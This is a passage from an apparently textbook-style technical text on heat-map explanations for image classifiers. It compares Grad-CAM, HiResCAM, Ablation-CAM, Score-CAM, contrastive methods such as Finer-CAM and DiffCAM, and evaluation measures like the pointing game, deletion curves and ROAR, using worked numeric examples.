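Grad-CAM gives the ignored cell the same heat as the cell that produced the whole score. It can even put all the heat on the ignored cell. If the activations were 0 and 2, the score would be 0, and the Grad-CAM map would be 0 and 3.

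Draelos and Carin identified this problem and proposed HiResCAM as a solution. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient before adding up the feature maps:

$$H_c(i,j) = \sum_k \frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} \, A^k_{ij}$$

If the last convolutional layer feeds directly into one fully connected layer, HiResCAM provably marks the locations that raise the score. Each gradient is then the cell's weight, and the map adds up to the score minus the bias. Each cell's value is exactly how much the score drops when that cell's features are deleted. If the network instead averages each feature map before the fully connected layer, CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM all give the same map after rescaling.

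The averaging also affects how Grad-CAM maps look. For each feature map, Grad-CAM can only keep the pattern of activations or reverse all its signs, whereas HiResCAM can strengthen or reverse individual cells. Draelos and Carin report that in ordinary photographs, Grad-CAM often marked larger and rounder areas than HiResCAM did. Grad-CAM can also mark too little. In one photograph, it marked only a potted plant, while HiResCAM showed that other parts of the picture had also contributed to that label.

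Neither method is exact when the head has several layers, as VGG-16's does, because the gradient then describes only the effect of small changes around the current activations. If the two inputs of the saturated unit described earlier were cells in a feature map, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM would leave both cells blank, although the output depends on them.

### A network with no access to part of the picture

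In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) tested Grad-CAM on networks they built so that the bottom of the picture couldn't affect the score. Any heat in that part of the map therefore had to be an error.

They began with a theorem about a small, untrained network. It has one convolutional layer with $V$ filters, a ReLU, a pooling step and one linear layer with a separate weight for every cell. The weights for the bottom half of the feature maps are zero, and all the others are random, with an average of zero and a variance of $\tau^2$. If $V$ is greater than 20, the expected Grad-CAM value at any cell satisfies

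$$\mathbb{E}\left[L_{ij}\right] \;\geq\; \frac{V-20}{\sqrt{V}} \, \sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}} \; \frac{\tau^2}{hw} \, \lVert m \rVert_2$$

where $h$ and $w$ are the height and width of the feature maps before pooling, $h'$ and $w'$ are those after it, and $m$ is the patch of the picture beneath the cell. The bound is positive wherever that patch isn't completely black, including in the half that the linear layer ignores. It is also larger for brighter patches.

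The ReLU accounts for part of this result. Reversing the sign of every weight in the linear layer would reverse the sign of the map before the ReLU, and both sets of weights are equally likely. The values at that stage therefore average zero, and the expected value of the final map is positive only because the ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. The theorem shows that Grad-CAM doesn't cancel out in the ignored area, but it doesn't show that every untrained network would produce a hot spot there. Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge that it covers only the start of training, which is why they also ran an experiment.

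For the experiment, they trained a modified VGG-16 on ImageNet. The network's last feature maps have 14 by 14 cells, and the researchers fixed the weights from the bottom nine rows at zero in the first layer of the head. The remaining five rows also depend on pixels well below their own position, so only the bottom 54 of the picture's 224 pixel rows (24%) have no influence at all. The network was still a reasonable classifier, choosing the correct label 66.5% of the time, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the restriction.

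They then made two sets of 100 pictures, each with two animals of the same kind, one above the other. For STACK-MIX, they joined the top 170 rows of one photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another from the same class. For STACK-GEN, they used an image generator to make more natural pictures of one animal on top of another, and cropped them so that the lower animal was mostly in the unseen area.

To measure the error, they squared the values in the unseen part of the map, added them up and took the square root, then divided the result by the same quantity for the whole map. This ratio is not the unseen area's share of the total heat. For a completely even map, it would be about 49%, although the unseen area covers only 24% of the picture.

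Grad-CAM's ratio averaged 22.7% on STACK-MIX and 21.6% on STACK-GEN, with standard deviations of 13.4 and 11.6 points. A single map with a ratio of 22.7% would have about 5% of the sum of its squared values in the unseen area. Grad-CAM therefore put much less heat there than an even map would, though it should have put none there.

HiResCAM had a ratio of exactly 0% on both sets because the gradients in the bottom nine rows are zero. This also left its maps blank over the bottom 61% of the picture. The pixels in the upper part of that blank area, about 37% of the picture, could still affect the score through the cells above them, but HiResCAM could never mark them. Its maps correctly showed which cells the head used, but not all the pixels that could affect the score. The size of this error is uncertain, because pixels at the edge of a cell's patch may have little effect.

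Taimeskhanov and colleagues designed the pictures to provoke the error. An animal in the unseen area activates the same filters as the one above it, and Grad-CAM applies each filter's weight at every location. It would probably have assigned less heat to a plain floor in the same place.

The choice of head matters more for interpreting the result. An averaging head gives every cell of a feature map the same weight, so nobody could switch off the bottom rows in this way, and averaging the gradients does no harm. Taimeskhanov and colleagues justify their theorem partly by noting that a single linear layer has been common since ResNet, but ResNet averages its feature maps before that layer. They leave an extension to such networks for future work. The experiment is strong evidence against trusting Grad-CAM on networks with VGG-style heads, but it doesn't show the same fault in ResNet-50.

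### Agreement with occlusion maps

Selvaraju and colleagues used occlusion as the standard for judging whether a heat map matches what the network depends on. They covered patches of 2,510 photographs, recorded how much the class score changed, and compared the resulting ranking of locations with the ranking in each heat map.

| Method | Rank correlation with occlusion |
|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.261 |
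| Grad-CAM | 0.254 |
| c-MWP | 0.220 |
| CAM | 0.208 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.168 |

The c-MWP method passes a class's evidence backwards through the network by a probabilistic rule. Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM is more faithful to the model than existing methods. The ranking supports this if occlusion is the right standard, but a correlation of 0.254 is weak. In their paper's opening figure, they describe the Grad-CAM and occlusion maps of one photograph as very similar, but that similarity evidently wasn't typical of all 2,510 photographs.

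The low figure doesn't show which of the two maps is wrong. Occlusion removes pixels, while Grad-CAM weights features, and Grad-CAM's ReLU leaves many cells tied at zero. The occlusion map also depends on settings such as patch size. For their opening figure, Selvaraju and colleagues tried patches from 10 to 90 pixels wide and preferred 35 because it balanced sharpness and smoothness. Grad-CAM poorly predicts the effect of covering a region, so it is better to measure that effect by covering the region directly.

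### Removing whole feature maps

Several later methods keep the weighted sum of feature maps but replace the gradients with the results of removal. Ablation-CAM sets one entire feature map to zero, recomputes the score, and uses the relative drop as the weight:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{s_c - s_c^{(k)}}{s_c}$$

where $s_c^{(k)}$ is the score without feature map $k$. According to *Cluster-CAM* (2023), the developers of Ablation-CAM argue that this avoids errors from saturated or exploding gradients. It takes one extra run per feature map, so the network that Chapagai and colleagues used, with 1,024 maps in its last layer, would need 1,024 runs. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* reports that methods without gradients typically take hundreds of times as long as those with them.

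Ablation-CAM measures the effect of removing a feature everywhere, but a heat map is meant to show which places matter. In the two-cell example, zeroing the only feature map lowers the score from 6 to 0, so that feature map gets a weight of 1. Both cells of the heat map then have a value of 2, so the ignored cell is as hot as the other one, as with Grad-CAM. On Taimeskhanov and colleagues' pictures, Ablation-CAM's ratios in the unseen area were 21.0% and 20.8%, hardly better than Grad-CAM's.

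Ablation-CAM can also distort the map where Grad-CAM is exact. Suppose an averaging head has no bias and two feature maps, (2, 0) with a weight of 3 and (0, 6) with a weight of 1. The averages are 1 and 3, so each map contributes 3 to a score of 6, and deleting either cell lowers the score by 3. Grad-CAM gives both cells the same value. Ablation-CAM gives both feature maps a weight of 0.5 and multiplies them by their activations, giving the cells values of 1 and 3. The second cell looks three times as important because its larger activation counts twice.

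*Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) also objects that Ablation-CAM's weights don't add up to the difference between the score with all the feature maps and the score with none. When feature maps interact, removing them one at a time has the same limits as covering one region at a time.

*Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) weights each feature map by using it to mask the picture. It enlarges the map to the size of the picture, rescales it to run from 0 to 1, and multiplies the picture by it. Areas where the feature is active stay visible, and the rest turn black or nearly black. The class score for this masked picture determines the map's weight. The method resembles RISE, except that its masks come from the network rather than being random. Darkening parts of the picture also brings back the problem of fills.

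Taimeskhanov and colleagues give the formula with a softmax over the scores. The softmax makes all the weights positive, so the map can't show evidence against the class. It can also make the weights very unequal. If two masked pictures get class scores of 9 and 4, the first picture's feature map gets about 148 times the weight of the second's.

Although Score-CAM masks actual pixels, its ratios in the unseen area were 19.9% and 18.5%. A feature map that responds to both animals leaves both visible in the masked picture, and the upper one keeps the score high. The feature map therefore gets a large weight and puts heat on the lower animal too. Measuring the weights by removal doesn't solve the problem if each weight applies to a whole feature map.

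DD-CAM searches for a small set of feature maps that preserves the classifier's top label when all the other maps are set to zero. Its search method comes from software debugging, where programmers cut an input down to the parts that still cause a crash. DD-CAM removes groups of feature maps, keeps each removal that leaves the label unchanged, and tries smaller groups when removing larger ones changes the label. It stops when removing any single remaining map would change the label. If only maps 2 and 4 out of eight are needed, it can discard maps 5 to 8 in one test before testing the rest in smaller groups.

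For averaging heads, Khadka and colleagues reduce the search to one test per feature map and claim the same guarantee. The shortcut as they describe it can fail. Suppose two feature maps each add 3 to the class's lead over its rival, and a third subtracts 5. The lead is 1, so removing either of the first two changes the label. The program therefore keeps both and removes the third. Either of the remaining maps would then be enough on its own to preserve the label.

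DD-CAM scored best in 15 of 18 comparisons of faithfulness on 2,000 ImageNet pictures and eight networks. Like the preservation game for pixels, it returns only one sufficient set when there may be several, and it requires the label to stay the same but not the confidence. For convolutional networks, it draws the heat map by giving each selected feature map a single weight, so it can still mark locations that the head does not use.

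### Transformers

A vision transformer has patch tokens in place of feature maps. Each token is a list of numbers, and software can arrange the tokens in a grid so that the numbers at each position in the lists form a feature map. Chapagai and colleagues did this for a transformer with 400 patch tokens of 768 numbers each. They weighted each map by its gradient averaged over the tokens, up to a constant factor, then added the weighted maps and applied a ReLU, as in standard Grad-CAM.

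Choosing the layer takes more care than in a convolutional network. In this type of transformer, the head's only input is the class token, an extra token that collects information from the patches through attention. After the last attention layer, the patch tokens can no longer affect the score, so their gradients are zero. Chapagai and colleagues therefore used the tokens that enter that layer.

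The sum identity doesn't hold there, because attention gives different patches different weights, and averaging the gradients loses those differences, as it did in the two-cell example. A token may also contain information from distant parts of the picture. In their X-ray study, Chapagai and colleagues found that the transformer's Grad-CAM maps were close to evenly spread, and they used LIME and SHAP as reference methods for that network instead.

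Eshghi and colleagues list methods designed for transformers. Some follow the attention weights, some pass relevance backwards through the layers, and others use the attention between the class token and the patches. They warn that attention alone isn't an explanation, partly because information also travels through connections that bypass the attention layers.

Removal is simpler in one respect, because each token belongs to one patch. DD-CAM sets patch tokens to zero just before the last block of layers and always keeps the class token. Khadka and colleagues say that the final attention layer then works only on the selected patches. But unless a zeroed token is also masked, it normally still receives some attention, which leaves less for the others. Jain and colleagues dropped the token completely at the start of the network, which avoids this problem and also prevents the patch from passing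 information to other tokens in earlier layers.

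## Comparing one class with another

A heat map for "ring-billed gull" marks the evidence for that label. Someone who expected "herring gull" wants to know why the classifier chose one gull over the other. Covering a region shows how the output changes without it, but explaining that choice requires a class contrast, which compares the evidence for the chosen class with the evidence for a named alternative.

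### Fact and foil

In "Contrastive Explanation" (1990), the philosopher Peter Lipton analysed questions of the form "Why P rather than Q?". P, the fact, is what happened, and Q, the foil, is an alternative that didn't happen. Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. One of his main findings was that people want to know why something happened instead of a particular alternative.

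People often leave the foil unstated. An example in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) explains why Elmo drank the water by saying he was thirsty. This is a good answer if the foil is drinking nothing, but not if the foil is drinking tea, because thirst is a reason to drink either. "Because he hates tea" would explain why he drank water rather than tea. The foil is therefore one particular alternative, not everything other than the fact.

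A foil also helps to pick out the causes worth mentioning. Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, notes that oxygen and a spark both cause a fire, but normally only the spark explains it. If the foil is the same room without a fire, oxygen can't explain the difference because it is present in both cases. *Explainable AI* (2017) repeats Lipton's argument that contrastive questions are often easier to answer, since answering them requires knowing only the difference between the two cases, not every cause of the event. Some philosophers object that an answer to "Why P rather than Q?" always includes part of an ordinary explanation of P.

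### Two gulls

Suppose a heat map has one cell for a gull's body and one for its beak, and for each class, the two cells' contributions add up to the class score.

| | Ring-billed gull | Herring gull | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Beak | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Class score | 8 | 6.5 | 1.5 |

The map for "ring-billed gull" highlights the body, which contributes three times as much as the beak. The map for "herring gull" also highlights the body, but a map of the difference between the two highlights only the beak.

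If ring-billed gull and herring gull are the only two classes, the probability of "ring-billed gull" is 0.82. Removing the body lowers the ring-billed gull score from 8 to 2 but leaves the probability at 0.82, because the herring gull score also falls by 6. Removing the beak lowers the ring-billed gull score by only 2, but the two scores are then equal, so the probability falls to 0.50.

Grad-CAM maps are class-specific, meaning they depend on the class the user selects. In the photograph of a dog and a cat from Selvaraju and colleagues, the map for "boxer" marks the dog and the map for "tiger cat" marks the cat. These maps are easy to tell apart because the animals are in different places. Maps for two gull classes can look almost identical, even though each is specific to its class, because the evidence for both comes from the same bird.

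### The choice of output

The comparison a heat map makes depends on which number it tracks. Suppose a classifier has only two classes, and covering a region lowers their scores from 5 and 4 to 4 and 1. The first class's score falls by one point, but its lead over the second grows from one point to three.

| Output tracked | Before | After | Importance of the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the first class | 5 | 4 | 1 |
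| Difference between the scores | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Probability of the first class | 0.73 | 0.95 | −0.22 |

All three importances are correct. The region contained evidence for the first class and more evidence for the second. A map of the first class's score would show the region as evidence for that class, while a map of its probability would show the region as evidence against it.

With many classes, the probability compares the chosen class with all the others at once. To compare it with a single foil, a user can take the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities, which equals the difference between the class scores:

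$$\ln\frac{p_c}{p_d} = s_c - s_d$$

This works with any number of other classes, so someone who receives only probabilities from a vendor's server can still make a contrastive map with occlusion or LIME. For occlusion, a region's importance for the difference between two class scores is its importance for one score minus its importance for the other. The same is true of LIME's coefficients if both fits use the same altered pictures and keep all the superpixels.

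### Contrastive gradients

Selvaraju and colleagues used the term "counterfactual explanations" for their maps made with reversed gradients, because removing the regions these maps mark should make the network more confident in the class. The maps don't compare that class with a specific second class. In the gull example, the body and the beak both raise the ring-billed gull's score, so the reversed map is blank and doesn't help separate the two species. *Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks* (2022) accordingly lists counterfactual and contrastive maps as different kinds of explanation.

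An older method, contrastive excitation backpropagation, compares a class such as "elephant" with everything else, rather than with another specific class such as "rhinoceros". As Li and colleagues describe it, the program builds an artificial "not elephant" output by reversing the weights of the "elephant" output, then subtracts one map from the other. This removes the evidence that the two outputs share.

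Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks*, let the user name the foil. Their contrastive version of Grad-CAM treats the foil $Q$ as if it were the correct label and computes the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. It then uses the gradients of this loss in place of the gradients of the class score. For a classifier, the loss is $-\ln p_Q$. If $\alpha_k^j$ is the ordinary Grad-CAM weight of feature map $k$ for class $j$, the new weight works out as

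$$\alpha_k^{P,Q} = \sum_j p_j\,\alpha_k^j - \alpha_k^Q$$

When the network is almost certain of the fact $P$, this is close to $\alpha_k^P - \alpha_k^Q$, the weight for the difference between the two scores. When the network is unsure, other classes also affect the map. With only two classes, the map is always proportional to the difference map, so it would mark the beak in the gull example.

In one picture, the ordinary map for "spoonbill" covered the bird's body, and the map for "spoonbill rather than flamingo" marked its neck. For a convertible compared with a coupé, the map marked the roof. The comparison can also be with a number. A network that rates picture quality gave a compressed photograph of a lighthouse a score of 0.58. The map for "0.58 rather than 0.75" marked the lighthouse, and the map for "0.58 rather than 1" also marked the cliff and parts of the sky.

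Naming a foil doesn't always change the map much. Prabhushankar and colleagues made contrastive maps for a picture of a bull mastiff, one for each of the other 999 ImageNet classes. Most of them marked the dog's face, as the ordinary map did. The face probably adds little to the score for "golf ball" or "minibus", so subtracting its contribution to those scores hardly changes the map. With "boxer", a similar breed, as the foil, the map marked the snout. These examples are plausible, but Prabhushankar and colleagues didn't report measuring whether covering the marked region changes the balance between the two classes.

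### Swapping regions between pictures

Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, tested the balance directly by copying material from a picture of the foil. Their method has four steps:

1. Take the picture to be explained and a second picture that the network assigns to the foil class.
2. Compute the last feature maps of both pictures.
3. Try replacing each cell of the first picture's features with each cell of the second's, and keep the replacement that raises the foil's probability most.
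4. Repeat until the network's answer changes to the foil.

The replaced cells show which parts of the first picture would have to change, and the copied cells show what those parts would have to look like. For a crested auklet and a red-faced cormorant, the method marked both beaks. With a grid of 7 by 7 cells, the first round tries 2,401 replacements, but each one requires rerunning only the classifier head. The program takes the best single replacement in each round, so the final set may not be the smallest possible.

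Swapping can also mark evidence missing from the picture. In one example with handwritten digits, the program copied a stroke into an empty area, which made the digit look more like a 4. Covering that empty area with the background colour would have changed nothing.

On CUB-200, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, changing the answer took an average of 7.4 replacements when the foil was random and 5.3 when it was a similar species. Goyal and colleagues also checked how much the first replacement depended on the choice of picture and foil. The marked cell was the same 78% of the time across different pictures of the same foil species, but only 42% of the time across different foil species.

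The copied features come from real pictures, but the combination may not correspond to any picture. In one case, the program replaced a bird's head with another bird's long legs. When Goyal and colleagues compared the replaced and copied regions, both were near the same body part only 20% of the time. Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Making Heads or Tails*, addressed this by requiring the two regions to show the same part. They also used several foil pictures at once, and reported that their explanations matched parts 27% more consistently.

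Goyal and colleagues also used the swaps to teach 26 graduate students to tell bird species apart. The students scored 78.8% on average with swaps as feedback, 74.3% with Grad-CAM maps and 71.1% with no explanation. The difference between swaps and Grad-CAM was significant only at a 51% confidence level, so it could easily be due to chance. The scores also measure how well the students learned the birds, and people can learn birds even from a map that misrepresents the network.

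### Finer-CAM and similar classes

Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, applied class contrast to collections with many similar classes. They started from a photograph of a blue grosbeak, for which Grad-CAM produced nearly the same map for "blue grosbeak" as for "grandala", another blue bird. The bird's blue body raised both scores. Eshghi and colleagues point out that Finer-CAM explains why a class's score is higher than another class's, rather than why it is high.

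Finer-CAM subtracts the foil's weights from the class's weights before adding up the feature maps:

$$\alpha_k^{c,d} = \alpha_k^c - \gamma\,\alpha_k^d$$

Here $c$ is the chosen class, $d$ is a similar class, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the comparison. The method needs no picture of the foil. By default, $\gamma$ is 0.6 and the program averages the result over the three most similar classes.

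The order of subtraction and Grad-CAM's ReLU matters, because the ReLU discards negative values. Suppose a cell contributes −1 to the chosen class and −4 to the foil. The difference is 3, so with $\gamma = 1$ Finer-CAM marks the cell as favouring the chosen class. The cell is zero in both finished Grad-CAM maps, so subtracting one map from the other gives zero. Zhang and colleagues found that subtracting finished maps gave noisy results. The example also shows that a hot cell in a contrastive map can be evidence against both classes, if it counts more heavily against the foil.

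The strength setting changes which part of the gull is hottest:

| Strength $\gamma$ | Body | Beak |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary Grad-CAM) | 6 | 2 |
| 0.6 (default) | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 1 (full difference) | 0 | 1.5 |

At the default setting, the body is hotter than the beak, even though the body contributes nothing to the difference between the species. The beak becomes hotter only when $\gamma$ is above about 0.73. A user who wants to know why the network chose one class over the other should set $\gamma$ to 1, because the default mixes the single-class map with the difference map.

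Zhang and colleagues tested the method on birds, cars, aircraft and fish, mostly with a vision transformer and a linear classifier trained on top of it. They masked the 5% of pixels ranked highest in each map and measured how far the probability of the chosen class fell. They then subtracted the fall for the most similar class and called the result the relative drop.

| Collection | Grad-CAM | Finer-CAM |
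|---|---|---|
| Birds-525 | 0.174 | 0.192 |
| CUB-200 | 0.101 | 0.112 |
| Cars | 0.055 | 0.060 |
| Aircraft | 0.097 | 0.113 |
| FishVista | 0.177 | 0.193 |

Adding the comparison produces small but consistent gains. It raised the relative drop in 29 of 30 cases across two networks, five collections and three base methods. On CUB-200, the share of heat inside the box around the bird also rose, from 0.582 to 0.629. An ordinary deletion test, which tracks only the chosen class, showed almost no difference. Its score, where lower is better, improved from 0.079 to 0.076 on Birds-525 and got slightly worse on FishVista.

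The relative drop favours Finer-CAM because both compare the chosen class with a similar one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that using the second-ranked class as the foil optimises this measure directly. With that foil alone, the relative drop on Birds-525 was 0.198, compared with 0.178 for the third-ranked class and 0.174 for the fourth. Ordinary Grad-CAM also scored 0.174. A map made for one foil was therefore little or no better than ordinary Grad-CAM at separating the chosen class from a different rival.

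Finer-CAM helps less when the chosen class has no close rival. It also failed to improve on Grad-CAM in several pictures that the network had misclassified, which is a drawback for anyone using contrastive maps to investigate mistakes.

### DiffCAM and groups of examples

Another method from 2025 replaces the foil class with a group of pictures. Li, Zhao and colleagues, in *DiffCAM*, average each feature map to get a list of numbers for every picture, then look for the features that best separate one picture from the group. The weights for the heat map are

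$$w = S^{-1}(z - \mu)$$

where $z$ is the list for the picture, $\mu$ is the group's average, and $S$ measures how much the group's members vary. If the features vary independently, each weight is the picture's distance from the average divided by the variation in that feature. Suppose a gull is 3 units above the herring gulls' average for both "dark beak band" and "pale body", and the variation is 1 for the band and 9 for the body. The weights are 3 and 1/3, because a pale body is less unusual in that group.

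The user chooses a comparison group to suit the question. The group can be pictures from all the other classes for "Why is this a 9?" or pictures of zeros for "Why is this not a 0?". It can also come from the same class, as when the researchers compared misclassified handwritten zeros with ordinary zeros. The maps marked breaks in the loop and stray strokes, which the researchers suspect caused the errors.

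DiffCAM doesn't use the class scores or the weights of the classifier head, so it can work on networks that have no classes. But its maps may include differences that don't affect the classifier's answer. If the ring-billed gull stands on snow and the herring gulls don't, the map could mark the snow even when the head gives snow no weight for either species. The maps did change when the researchers randomised a network's weights, as they should. But changing only the head's weights would leave the map the same, as long as the group stayed the same.

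Replacing the pixels that DiffCAM marked in 1,000 ImageNet pictures lowered the classifier's probability about as much as replacing the pixels that competing methods marked. The differences DiffCAM finds therefore seem to matter to the classifier in many cases. Contrasts between classes were harder to get right. On CUB-200, the researchers compared the maps with lists of body parts that distinguish pairs of species. The figures below are for similar species.

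| Method | Precision | Recall | Overlap of parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region swapping (Goyal and colleagues) | 0.57 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| CounteRGAN | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| GALORE | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| DiffCAM | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

CounteRGAN generates altered pictures, and GALORE combines several heat maps. DiffCAM did best or tied for best on each measure, but its recall was 0.17, so it found only about a sixth of the listed parts. The network may account for some of the shortfall, since a classifier can tell two classes apart without using every difference that an ornithologist would list.

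The researchers also scored the maps against areas people had marked on chest X-rays, using a measure that combines precision and recall. For pneumonia, DiffCAM scored 0.492 and Grad-CAM 0.467. For pneumothorax (air around a lung), DiffCAM scored 0.093 and Grad-CAM 0.076.

### Choosing the foil

*Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems* (2024) notes that the causes that explain a fact relative to one foil, or alternative, generally don't explain it relative to another. The same is true of heat maps. For a photograph of an Andean siskin, Grad-CAM marked the yellow neck and chest. Finer-CAM marked the wing when the foil was a Patagonian sierra finch, the head when it was a canary, and the back when it was a bananaquit.

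According to *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), existing techniques commonly set the foil to the closest outcome that would change the model's decision. The paper argues for using the answer the person had in mind instead, because the explanation is meant to correct that person's reasoning.

The two choices can give different maps. Suppose the gull photograph also shows the wingtips, which contribute 1 to "ring-billed gull" and 1 to "herring gull". A third species has the same body and beak evidence as the ring-billed gull but gets nothing from the wingtips. The scores are now 9 for the ring-billed gull, 8 for the third species and 7.5 for the herring gull. A program that picks the runner-up as the foil would mark the wingtips, although only the beak separates the ring-billed gull from the herring gull. Averaging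 over both foils would mark the wingtips and the beak, and a birdwatcher couldn't tell from the map which one separates those two gulls.

The runner-up class is a reasonable default for a developer who is looking for likely confusions and has no particular alternative in mind. The caption should always name the foil, because two correct maps of the same picture can mark different places if their foils differ.

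The foil, or comparison class, also has to be one that the network scores. A classifier that separates only "pneumonia" from "no pneumonia" allows a single comparison, which its ordinary heat map may already show. Its scores can't tell a radiologist why a shadow is pneumonia rather than fluid from heart failure, because it has no score for heart failure.

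## Localisation and faithfulness as different properties

Localisation is how well a heat map matches the region that people have marked as the object or finding. Faithfulness is how well it matches what the model's output depends on under a stated intervention, such as covering pixels with grey. Measuring localisation requires only the heat map and a hand-drawn outline, whereas measuring faithfulness requires running the classifier many more times on altered pictures.

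### Measures of localisation

The pointing game uses only the hottest pixel of each map. A map scores a hit if that pixel lies inside the marked region, and Li and colleagues give the result as

$$PG = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}}$$

If 14 maps out of 20 score a hit, the result is 70%.

Two other measures use more of the map. One is the share of the total heat that falls inside the marked region. The other, intersection over union, is the area shared by the marked region and the part of the map above some threshold, divided by the total area the two cover together.

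Suppose a photograph has five regions of equal size, and the muzzle, ears and body make up the dog. Two maps distribute their heat as follows:

| Region | Dog map | Snow map |
|---|---|---|
| Muzzle | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Ears | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Body | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Snow | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Sky | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The dog map scores a hit and has 80% of its heat on the dog. Its two hottest regions are two of the dog's three, so the overlap is 2/3. The snow map scores a miss and has 45% of its heat on the dog. Its two hottest regions are the snow and the muzzle, so the overlap is 1/4.

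These figures mean little unless they are compared with chance. The dog fills 60% of this picture, so a randomly chosen pixel would be a hit 60% of the time, and a completely even map would have 60% of its heat on the dog.

Li and colleagues point out that localisation measures assume a well-trained classifier uses the object itself. They add that a good map need not cover the whole object, because a few parts may determine the label. A map that correctly marks only an animal's muzzle would have a low overlap with the whole animal.

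### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion curve tests how a map ranks pixels. The program removes pixels from hottest to coldest and records the class probability after each step. The score is the area under the curve, and a smaller area is better because it means the probability fell early.

Suppose the classifier in the example relies mainly on the snow:

| Share removed | Dog map: last region removed | Probability | Snow map: last region removed | Probability |
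|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 0.90 | – | 0.90 |
| 20% | Muzzle | 0.88 | Snow | 0.24 |
| 40% | Ears | 0.86 | Muzzle | 0.22 |
| 60% | Snow | 0.20 | Ears | 0.20 |
| 80% | Body | 0.15 | Body | 0.15 |
| 100% | Sky | 0.10 | Sky | 0.10 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives an area under the curve of 0.2 × (0.45 + 0.88 + 0.86 + 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.05), or about 0.52, for the dog map and about 0.26 for the snow map. The dog map scores better on all three measures of localisation, but its deletion score is twice as high, which is worse.

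An insertion curve instead starts from a blank or blurred picture and restores the hottest pixels first, so a larger area under the curve is better. A related measure, iterative removal of features, removes whole superpixels in order of average heat and gives a higher score when the probability falls faster.

Insertion and deletion can give the same map conflicting scores, because the early steps of insertion test whether the marked region is sufficient for the prediction, while the early steps of deletion test whether it is necessary. For the photograph of two huskies, a map that marks only one dog scores well on insertion and poorly on deletion.

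### Retraining and debiased removal

Both curves come from running the classifier on pictures with large holes, so the off-distribution objection applies to them too. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large the problem can be by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on whole pictures fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New ResNet-50 networks trained on the damaged pictures reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed for the labels was still there.

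Their remedy is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute a heat map for every training picture and every test picture.
2. Replace the hottest pixels, from 10% to 90% of each picture, with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training pictures.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test pictures. The faster it falls as more pixels go, the better the map.

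Hooker and colleagues checked the procedure on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 useless ones first. When they removed features in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. When they retrained it, accuracy stayed the same until all 12 useless features were gone and they began removing the useful ones.

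On three large collections of photographs, pixel gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking. Two methods that combine the maps of 15 noisy copies of a picture did much better. The test did not include occlusion, LIME or Grad-CAM. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, and Grad-CAM was among the best methods. According to the paper, Grad-CAM's smooth maps may have helped, since smoothing another method's maps brought them up to the same level. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias in ROAR towards blurry maps, so Grad-CAM's result may partly reflect the smoothness of its maps.

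A more basic limit, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, is that ROAR tests new networks rather than the one the maps explain. Suppose the original classifier uses only snow, and its maps correctly mark the snow. ROAR removes the snow, and the new networks learn to recognise dogs instead. Accuracy hardly falls, so the correct maps get a bad score. ROAR therefore shows whether the marked pixels held information that a network couldn't find elsewhere in the picture, which depends on the data as much as on the classifier.

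ROAD, or "remove and debias", keeps the original classifier, which saves the computation needed for retraining. It fills the removed pixels with values interpolated from their neighbours, which makes the holes less conspicuous. Like blur, this fill may preserve some of the evidence. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* found the blurriness bias in ROAD too.

### Four combinations

A map can do well or badly on each property separately, and published studies contain examples of every combination.

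A map may mark the same object that the classifier relied on. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) trained a small network to recognise 38 hand signs. The network's Grad-CAM maps lay on the signing hand, and deletion curves, insertion curves and a test with randomised weights supported the conclusion that its predictions depended on the hand. The network could still have relied partly on what particular people's hands look like, since its accuracy was 96.37% on an ordinary split of the pictures but 85.18% when the test pictures came from six people absent from training.

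A map may mark the object even if the marked places had no special influence on the output. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) built a detector for AI-generated photographs in online shop reviews. They made maps for 200 photographs in which an AI tool had edited a known region. Two types of map did not use the detector. One was a blob in the centre of the picture, and the other showed the picture's edges. The table gives the pointing-game result and how much more the detector's score fell, on average, when blur replaced each map's highest-ranked regions than when it replaced random regions. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

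| Map | Pointing game | Extra fall in score |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 0.650 | 0.015 (−0.009 to 0.040) |
| Occlusion | 0.605 | 0.176 (0.139 to 0.220) |
| Centre | 0.560 | 0.037 (−0.055 to 0.098) |
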